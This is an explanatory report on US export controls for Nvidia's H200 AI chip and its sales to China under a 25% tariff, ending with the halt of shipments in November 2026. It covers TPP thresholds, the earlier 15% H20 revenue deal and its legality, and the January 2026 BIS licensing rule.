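# Nvidia's H200 sales to China under the 25% tariff, and their halt in November 2026

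## The H200 chip and the US rules on selling AI chips to China

In December 2025, President Donald Trump said Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the United States received a 25% share. The government collected its share as a tariff, so the chips passed through the United States on their way to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

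Nvidia itself stopped shipping the chips to China even though it had US export approval, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. To use the model, a computer multiplies the parameters by numbers that stand for the input, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of these multiplications and additions at the same time.

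Training sets a model's parameters. Developers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right one, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. Training the biggest models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. Companies also need chips for research on new designs and training methods, and OpenAI used most of its computing power for such research in 2024.

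A chip's computing speed is the number of operations it can do per second. Its memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can move per second between its memory and its processor. Memory bandwidth often matters more than computing speed for inference, because a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each token.

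A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory, so it takes about 15 milliseconds to read the whole model once. Generating one token requires one such read and roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which the H200 can do in less than a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

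Operators get around this by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, so the amount of memory limits the batch size. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the older H100 at running Llama 2 70B, a model of this size, although the two chips compute at the same speed. According to the small print, the H200 ran with a batch of 32 and the H100 with a batch of 8. The larger batch probably accounts for most of the gain.

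During training, the chip handles many tokens at once and does far more arithmetic for each byte it reads, so computing speed matters more.

### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls and grants licenses, sorts AI chips mainly by a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

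TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP can therefore be calculated by multiplying the datasheet's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the input numbers. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

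Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a footnote marks this figure as "with sparsity". The footnote also appears in a reseller's version of the datasheet, AceCloud's *Nvidia H200 GPU Datasheet* (2026). "With sparsity" means the figure assumes that developers have set enough of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip those multiplications and run up to twice as fast. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, so the published figure has to be halved.

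- H200 at 16 bits: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.
- H200 at 8 bits: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
- H20 at 16 bits: 148 × 16 = 2,368.
- H20 at 8 bits: 296 × 8 = 2,368.

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier US limits. Its speeds come from a seller's listing in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, and they need no halving: 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives the same TPP of 2,368. Anyone who forgets to halve the H200's figure gets 31,664, which would put the chip far above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set in January 2026. (These figures are for the standard H200. A lower-power version, the H200 NVL, comes out at 13,368.)

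### The H200 among Nvidia's chips

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. Nvidia followed Hopper with Blackwell and then Vera Rubin. The table lists at least one chip from each generation. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, without sparsity.

| Chip | Generation | 16-bit speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
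| H20 | Hopper | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Early 2024 |
| H100 | Hopper | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| H200 | Hopper | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 | March 2024 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 2024 |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin | 4,000 | 140,000 | 19.2 | Second half of 2026 |

For the B200, Nvidia publishes the speed of a set of eight chips, with sparsity, so the table gives a sixteenth of that figure. The bandwidth is an eighth of the 64 terabytes per second that Nvidia gives for its eight-chip system, and the year is that of the system's first datasheet (Nvidia, 2024). Rubin's TPP is much higher than its 16-bit speed would suggest because the chip performs best with shorter numbers. Nvidia lists 17,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 17,500 × 8 = 140,000. Rubin's date is Nvidia's forecast for volume production, as reported in Kampman's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer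 at CES*.

The H200's release date comes from *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Some sources instead give November 2023, when Nvidia announced the chip. The H100's bandwidth comes from *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, an entry in a hardware catalog, and is consistent with Nvidia's statement that the H200 has 1.4 times as much bandwidth.

The H100 and the H200 have the same processor but different memory. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the H200 has six stacks of memory chips, of a more advanced type than the H100's five. This makes the H200 better at inference but doesn't change its TPP.

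Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed by 85% but kept most of the memory bandwidth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it a degraded H200. The H20 is poor for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Before its launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that one of Nvidia's three new chips for China would beat the H100 by over 20% at language model inference. That must be the H20, since the other two have about a quarter of the H100's bandwidth or less. TPP does not measure memory, so a chip can score low and still be very useful.

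ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, stressed that the H200 was no longer America's best chip. The gap has since widened, as Rubin chips with almost nine times its TPP are now in production. But the H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and American companies were still using Hopper chips like it in late 2025. According to Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026), 18 of the 20 largest known AI computing clusters then ran mainly on H100s or H200s, and H200 systems could come close to Blackwell systems in training at roughly 50% higher cost.

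### How an export license works

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer, usually up to a maximum quantity and with conditions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for these licenses, and under it the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. An exporter finds the entry that fits its product and checks whether it requires a license for the destination. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other government departments.

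TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, but US export controls also cover foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment.

BIS can approve an application, attach restrictive conditions, announce that it intends to refuse, or return the application without a decision. The law generally bars BIS from publishing what companies tell it in their applications, unless it finds that publication is in the national interest, so the public learns who holds an H200 license mostly from companies and the press.

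BIS also has a review policy for each kind of export, which sets out how it will assess license applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. In practice, refusal was almost certain, according to the law firm Fenwick. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges each application on its merits, but the exporter still needs a license and BIS can still refuse it.

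The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Few companies will prepare an application that they expect to lose, so BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year. But a change of review policy does not permit any shipments. Headlines in January 2026 that said the United States had "approved" H200 sales confused the new review policy with permission to ship.

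### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS first restricted AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022. It argued that advanced chips train AI models, which can help design and operate weapons and surveillance systems. The rule applied to chips that passed two thresholds, one for computing performance (4,800 on a measure very close to today's TPP) and one for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips.

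The first rule controlled only chips that met both its processing performance (TPP) and connection speed thresholds, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections and sold them legally. BIS concluded that these were nearly as good as the controlled chips for training AI models, and on October 17, 2023 it issued a second rule, which took effect a month later. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, BIS dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-center chip under full control.

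BIS also worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers. It could have lowered the threshold to 1,600 for everything, but that would have caught old data-center chips and gaming chips that it had no wish to control. Instead it added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. This roughly separates modern designs from older ones. A data-center chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more came under full control if its density was at least 5.92. Below that BIS set a middle tier with a lighter procedure, for chips with:

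- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20 falls just under all of these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of 2.9 against 3.2.

The H200 exceeds every threshold. Its TPP is 3.3 times the main threshold of 4,800. The Institute for Progress says almost ten times, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold. Its density is about 19, scaling up from the H20's figure and assuming the two chips have the same area. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for licenses to sell such chips to China, and CSET gave the H100 as an example of a chip for which BIS would probably refuse a license. Because the H200 reached the market only after the rule was in force, Nvidia could never freely sell it to China.

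The 2023 rule also applied to Chinese companies abroad. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, for example, would probably be refused an export license, just as its parent would. But CSET pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still pay for remote access to advanced chips in data centers that other firms owned.

### Two permissions for one delivery

Buyers in mainland China can receive chips only if BIS grants a US export license and the Chinese authorities approve the import. The Chinese authorities decide separately and for their own reasons.

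Beijing's likely reason for holding back chips that Chinese companies want is to build up China's own chipmakers, since companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from them. ITIF said the American ban had been doing exactly what China wanted. When Washington relaxed its policy in January 2026, Invezz reported both American approval and Chinese hesitation in its headline.

Nvidia can decide not to ship even if it holds a valid license and its customer has import approval.

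## The August 2025 deal: 15% of H20 sales

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses. Nvidia's deal covered the H20, but the company sold very few under it, mostly because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. The deal still started the legal argument that later led Washington to collect its share of H200 sales as an import tariff.

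### The license requirement of April 2025

Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China without a license because the chip's computing speed was just below the 2023 limits. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license. According to an Nvidia filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for connections to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government was now restricting chips for their bandwidth, which was the H20's strength, as well as for their computing speed.

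On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) reported that the government said it was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. One group quoted by Fidelity thought this had already happened, writing that the Chinese internet company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing rules on supercomputers.

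The license requirement worked like a ban for months, although it was not formally one. Nvidia had H20s in stock and had committed to buying more from its suppliers, so it first expected to write off about $5.5 billion. In its results for the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. Without the requirement, H20 sales would have been about $7.1 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so Nvidia lost roughly $2.5 billion of revenue in the last 18 days of the quarter.

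### How Trump and Huang arrived at 15%

In July, three months after the halt, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia still needed licenses. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, visited Trump at the White House on Friday, August 8. News of the 15% deal came out over the weekend, Newsio (2025) reported, and Trump confirmed it at a press conference on Monday.

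Trump said Huang had asked for permission to sell the H20 in China. In reply, Trump told Huang to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release", according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). Trump asked for 20% and Huang bargained it down to 15%. Nothing in this account connects either number to the cost of handling the licenses or to the risk of selling the chips. (Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump had opened at 50%, but that was a later negotiation, over the H200, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reported.)

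Trump called the H20 obsolete and said China already had an equivalent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also argued that the chips raised no national security concerns, and called the deal a "beta test" that might eventually extend to other industries, according to Fortune (2025). It is hard to see why the government had required a license for the H20 in April if it was harmless, and a payment to the Treasury would not make a dangerous chip any safer.

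On a quarter with $7.1 billion of H20 sales, 15% comes to about $1.1 billion. But the day after Trump's press conference, the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the specifics of the deal, The National (2025) reported.

Nvidia's filings for the rest of 2025 suggest that it never finished. In the filing for the quarter to July 27, Nvidia wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had not published a regulation to require it. Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, told investors the same in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). (The title refers to Nvidia's fiscal year, which ended in January 2026.)

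In its filing for the quarter to October 26, Nvidia still reported no regulation, but it now described the government's expected share as "15% or more" of the revenue from licensed sales of its products, not just the H20. It warned that if the government issued such a regulation, the company might be unable to pass the cost on to customers and might face lawsuits.

The licenses didn't create an obligation either. A BIS official said they did not list the payment as a condition, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Any obligation would therefore have to come from a spoken agreement or an unpublished contract.

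### The ban on license fees

Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an export license application, from its filing to the decision. Several former officials cited this provision within days of the announcement.

*Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that the 15% is plainly such a fee, since it applies to the sales the licenses permit. The government could reply that the law only mentions applications, whereas Nvidia would owe the 15% on sales it made afterwards. That reply is hard to believe, because Trump described the payment as the price of the permission. But nobody knows how a judge would read the sentence. No court appears to have interpreted it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

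The act also exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review. Dong argues that courts could still review a decision that violates a clear and mandatory prohibition in the agency's own statute. Dong's more basic objection is that a charge designed to raise revenue is a tax, and only Congress can create taxes.

### The Export Clause

Even Congress could not have authorized a tax on exports, because Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states, which depended on crop exports, had wanted this protection because Congress might otherwise tax their trade to benefit the North. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1990s matter most for the Nvidia deal.

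United States v. IBM (1996) concerned a federal tax on premiums that Americans paid to foreign insurers, which was not aimed at exports. IBM had bought such insurance for goods it was shipping to its foreign subsidiaries, and it sought a refund of the tax. In 1915 the Supreme Court had struck down a similar tax on insurance for exports, reasoning that insurance was so much a part of exporting that taxing the insurance meant taxing the exports.

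The government asked the Court to overrule the 1915 decision instead of arguing that the two taxes differed. It pointed out that the Court had since allowed states to levy general taxes on imported goods as long as the taxes did not single out those goods. The Court refused and ruled for IBM. The newer cases concerned a differently worded clause that restricts the states, while the Export Clause restricts Congress and has no exception for taxes that treat exports and other goods alike.

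The clause does not bar ordinary income tax on an exporter's profits, because that tax falls on all income and not on goods leaving the country. So the government could tax Nvidia's profits from China like any others. A charge on export sales alone is much harder to defend after IBM, where the Court struck down even a tax that applied to exporters and non-exporters alike.

The government can also charge exporters for services, and United States v. U.S. Shoe (1998) set out how to tell such a user fee from a tax. Congress had imposed a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo passing through American ports and put the money into a fund for maintaining harbors. The government called this a user fee, but the Court unanimously ruled that, at least for exports, it "bears the indicia of a tax" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China*).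 The Court's reason was that the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much a ship uses a harbor. The size of the ship, its time in port and the services it needs would be better measures. Under the charge, an exporter would owe $1,250 on a million dollars' worth of shoes but only $125 on $100,000 worth of gravel, even if the gravel traveled in a bigger ship that needed a deeper channel.

The 15% payment fits this test poorly because it rises with the price and number of chips sold, while the work of reviewing a license stays about the same. Nobody has identified a government service that would cost $1.1 billion a quarter. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that the payment did not have the usual form of a tax, but was clearly not a user fee, and that there was nothing else to call it.

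### The defense of a voluntary payment

Reason (2025) found the deal "straightforwardly unconstitutional" at first sight, but added that such deals may technically pass legal scrutiny. The Export Clause forbids taxes on exports, and the main defense is that the payment was not a tax, because taxes are compulsory and Nvidia agreed to pay. Nvidia had no right to a license, so it could have turned the offer down and been no worse off. On this view the two sides made a contract, and it helps the government that no regulation or license condition forced Nvidia to pay.

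But the government had itself created the obstacle it was offering to remove. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely until April, but by August it had to pay to do so. Courts do not usually let the government get around a constitutional ban by making people agree to the forbidden thing in exchange for a permit. Nvidia also didn't describe the payment as a gift. Asked about the deal, a spokesperson said the company follows the rules the government sets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. And if the payment really was voluntary, Nvidia could have kept the licenses and stopped paying, which Trump surely did not intend.

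A better defense against the Export Clause is that TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and the chips can go to China without entering the United States. The clause protects goods "exported from any State", and Dong concedes that some court decisions limit it to goods that leave from the United States, though the Supreme Court has not settled the question. This defense does not answer the ban on license fees, and it is weaker for the H200, because the later arrangement sends those chips through the United States.

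Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, apparently shared some of these doubts. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter had warned the company that there was no legal or constitutional basis for paying the government directly. Meeks described Teter's closed-door interview in December 2026. *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reported that the administration devised the 25% tariff after Teter's warning.

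These arguments matter only if someone brings them to court. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they also had the least reason to, because they could have lost their licenses if they won. Dong lists others who might have standing (the legal right to sue because of an injury), including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, and states that would collect less corporate tax. The Congressional Research Service is less sure that anyone has standing. A rival would have struggled to show much injury from the H20 sales in particular, because Nvidia sold so few of the chips.

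### Beijing's response and the sales that followed

While Washington argued over its share of H20 sales, the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy the chips. After American lawmakers proposed that AI chips include location-tracking features, Beijing publicly asked whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia replied that its chips had none, but said the question had discouraged customers. Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported that Beijing also urged Chinese businesses to rely on local suppliers.

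On September 15, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken a promise it made to China when it bought the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia had promised not to discriminate against Chinese customers, and the regulators found that it had done so by selling them weaker chips. American law required Nvidia to sell them the weaker chips. Nvidia later wrote in its filing for the October quarter that the Chinese government had restricted customers from buying, importing or using its data-center chips, including those it had designed for China.

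In late August, Huang said there was interest in the H20 and that Nvidia had supply ready to ship. Kress told investors that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if the geopolitical problems eased, though the company left these sales out of its forecast. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s that quarter.

| Quarter ending | H20 revenue | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
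| April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Sold before the license requirement |
| July 27, 2025 | About $650 million | All from a customer outside China; no sales to customers based in China |
| October 26, 2025 | About $50 million | Sold under the August licenses |
| January 2026 | About $10 million | Calculated from the total of about $60 million under the licenses |

According to TrendForce, Kress said in November that the large orders never came because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China, across all products, fell to $3.0 billion in the October quarter from $8.1 billion a year earlier.

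The total of about $60 million comes from Nvidia's February 2026 annual report. At 15%, the government's share would have been about $9 million. It is unclear whether Nvidia paid it.

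## The December 2025 decision and the January 2026 licensing rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries. He wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America" in return, according to the text on investingLive, a financial news site. A White House official confirmed that Trump meant 25%, according to The Express Tribune's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

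Trump did not specify in his post who would pay the 25%, how many chips Nvidia could sell or how customers could get approval. He wrote that sales would go ahead "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", and the Commerce Department was still working out the details. The White House official said the government would collect the 25% as an import tax when the chips came from Taiwan to the United States, where they would go through a security review before being sent to China.

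Trump excluded the Blackwell and Rubin chips by name. The Express Tribune reported that Blackwell chips were about 1.5 times faster than the H200 at training and five times faster at inference. AMD and Intel could expect the same approach for their chips.

Nvidia still could not ship any H200s to China, because the social media post had not changed the rule that BIS review H200 applications under a presumption of denial. BIS changed that rule in mid-January.

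### Why the administration chose the H200

The decision grew out of the H20's failure in China. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Beijing had told companies not to buy the H20, and that some White House officials thought this had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by removing a competitor. The officials hoped the H200 was powerful enough for Beijing to allow it in. This made the chip's power a reason to sell it, whereas the earlier controls had allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China because they were weak.

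Huang made the same case in Washington in the first week of December, saying, "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China, they won't accept that" (Taipei Times, 2025).

Officials considered everything from selling China no AI chips to selling it every kind in order to overwhelm Huawei, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Trump had already ruled out selling every kind in November, when he said that only American customers should have Blackwell chips, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. That left the H200 as the best chip Nvidia could offer China.

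Bloomberg's source, a person familiar with the deliberations, also said that Trump saw less risk in the H200 because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Huawei can match an Nvidia system by using more chips in each of its own, but that doesn't mean it can build enough systems for the whole Chinese market. If it could, Chinese companies would have had much less use for the H200.

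### Who struck the deal

News reports disagree about who negotiated the arrangement. Technopolis News wrote that Huang and Trump brokered it. Reuters called it a licensing agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing". The German broadcaster DW reported that Trump made the announcement after reaching an agreement with Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

The best evidence for the first account is Huang's testimony to two House committees on December 1, 2026. Nvidia's board had reinstated him as chief executive 11 days after the resignation. According to Cameron, Huang said that Trump started at 50% for the H200. Huang suggested 15%, the rate in the H20 deal. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said.

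Huang was under oath, but there may be few records to check his account against. He usually spoke with Trump alone and by phone, and he does not routinely keep messages, according to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026). The two committee chairmen also counted 138 answers of "I do not recall", according to *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026).

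The timing also suggests that Huang had influence, since he met Trump on December 3, five days before the post. When reporters asked Trump whether he had made clear which chips Nvidia could sell to China, he answered "He knows", according to The Star's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang after discussion about export controls* (2025). That same week, lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill, as Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Nvidia and the White House had opposed it. *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) treated the H200 decision as a sign of Huang's close relationship with the president.

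The case for a deal between governments starts with Trump and Xi's meeting in October 2025. According to investingLive, Trump said afterwards that they had discussed chips, though not Blackwell, and that the Chinese would talk to Nvidia and others about taking some. Stocktwits' *NVDA Stock Declines After Trump Says He Did Not Discuss Blackwell Chips* reported that he also said the administration would authorize many other chips for China. In the December post, Trump wrote that Xi had "responded positively".

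None of this shows that Beijing agreed to anything. Trump wrote that he had informed Xi, and the decision followed weeks of deliberation with Trump's own advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) reported that on December 3, just after his meeting with Trump, Huang did not know whether China would accept the H200. Huang later denied under oath that Chinese officials had asked for help getting the H200 released. The day after Trump's post, China's foreign ministry said only that cooperation with the United States should bring "mutual benefits".

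Beijing's behavior in the following weeks is also evidence against a prior agreement. In mid-January, Chinese customs authorities told agents that Nvidia's chips could not enter the country, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Beijing might have been holding out for better terms, but it would be odd for a government to turn the chips away just after negotiating their sale.

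The two accounts probably describe different parts of the decision. The talks with Xi seem to have made Trump more willing to sell China something better than the H20, while Trump and Huang settled the price. Despite its description of the agreement, Reuters also mentions Huang's months of lobbying.

### Which chips and exports the January rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its new rule on January 13, 2026, and the rule took effect two days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

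A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if it is under two limits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set at:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of less than 21,000, and
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM is the type of memory AI chips use. The second figure is the memory bandwidth of the whole chip, including any memory outside its package. The two limits only determine which chips get the easier review, and do not add a license requirement for any chip. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that meet both limits.

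Nvidia also has to export the chips from the United States to a user in mainland China or Macau. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States first, where the government collects the 25% tariff, which the rule itself does not mention.

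Transfers within China also face a presumption of denial, so a buyer that wants to pass its chips on to another Chinese company would need a new license and would probably not get it. Shipments to Chinese companies' data centers abroad face the same presumption. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Singapore. This is odd, since American officials could probably inspect a data center in Singapore more easily, and BIS gives no reason for it.

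### Conditions on the chip and on American supply

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to make nine certifications or promise to submit them before export. Otherwise, BIS reverts to a presumption of denial.

Nvidia first has to tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It must also report the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any changes since launch.

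An independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. It can test a sample it picks from the batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, run the tests there, have no Chinese parent company and hold no stake in the seller or the buyer. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters who use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another. The tests would catch a chip that is more powerful than the license application says, but they don't check how the buyer uses it.

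Nvidia must also certify that the sale will not delay American customers' existing or new orders for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had just helped to defeat, had a similar aim. Nvidia must further certify that the sale will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This is hard to guarantee when TSMC's factories are full, because a production slot for the H200 might otherwise have gone to a chip for an American customer. Nvidia could most easily meet this second requirement by selling chips it already had in stock.

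The rule also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States between the chip's American launch and the date of the application. BIS's introduction to the rule applies the percentage to the number of chips, while the regulation itself applies it to their combined TPP. The two methods give the same limit for a single model, but would differ if BIS counted the standard H200 and the slower H200 NVL as one product.

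BIS wrote that it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap is stricter than it looks, because it compares H200s only with H200s, and American customers also have Blackwell chips. Even a full quota of H200s would therefore leave China with much less than half as much Nvidia computing power as American customers have. However, each eligible chip has its own quota, so AMD's sales do not count against Nvidia's quota.

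### Conditions on the buyer and its customers

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the deal may be on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Organizations on the list and military users may not get remote access to the chips either.

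This condition uses BIS's own definitions of a military user, so a company can qualify even if it is on the Pentagon list, the US Defense Department's list of companies it says are linked to China's military. BIS approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the House Foreign Affairs Committee described as designated Chinese military companies, according to Cameron.

The other conditions mostly concern cloud companies, which rent out computing time. The buyer must describe how it checks its customers' identities and physically protects the chips. It must also list the remote users it expects to serve who are in, or have their headquarters or parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The buyer may rent to Chinese customers as long as BIS knows who they are.

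BIS also bars cloud companies from transferring the weights (the parameters) of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the license, unless BIS authorizes it. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Read strictly, the rule would stop them from publishing the weights of models they trained on licensed H200s, although BIS does not discuss this case.

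Under the last restriction, the company may not give a military user or any other barred party remote access, even indirectly, to an "algorithm" trained on the chips. If that word covers finished models, a company that trained a public chatbot on H200s would have to keep the Chinese army from using it over the internet.

### An application for 50,000 H200s

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 50,000 standard H200s for a data center near Shanghai. It plans to train its own models on some and rent out the rest.

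The H200 qualifies under the rule's two technical limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 is about 75% of the limit, and its bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is about 74% of the limit.

The order must also meet the volume cap. Its combined TPP is 50,000 × 15,832, or about 792 million. American customers must have received at least twice that, about 1,583 million, which equals 100,000 H200s. If Nvidia had already exported 30,000 H200s to other Chinese buyers, the total would be 80,000, and American customers would need to have received at least 160,000. The American total cannot include H200s that American companies use in data centers abroad.

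BIS did not publish how many H200s Nvidia shipped for use in the United States, so it is unclear how close Nvidia came to the cap. According to Cameron, BIS eventually approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. Delivering all of them would have kept Nvidia within the cap only if it had shipped about 1.16 million for use in the United States.

Nvidia then collects the buyer's part of the application. The cloud company describes its customer checks and security, lists its intended remote users, and gives assurances about military use and model weights. Almost all its customers are probably Chinese, so the list could be very long, and it will be out of date as soon as a new customer signs up. Nvidia, not the buyer, makes all nine certifications to BIS, and for several of them it has to rely on what the buyer says.

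BIS and other government departments then decide whether to grant the license, and they can refuse it even if the application meets every condition. If they approve, Nvidia brings the chips to the United States, gives the laboratory samples from each batch to test, and sends BIS the results before export. The buyer still needs import approval from the Chinese authorities.

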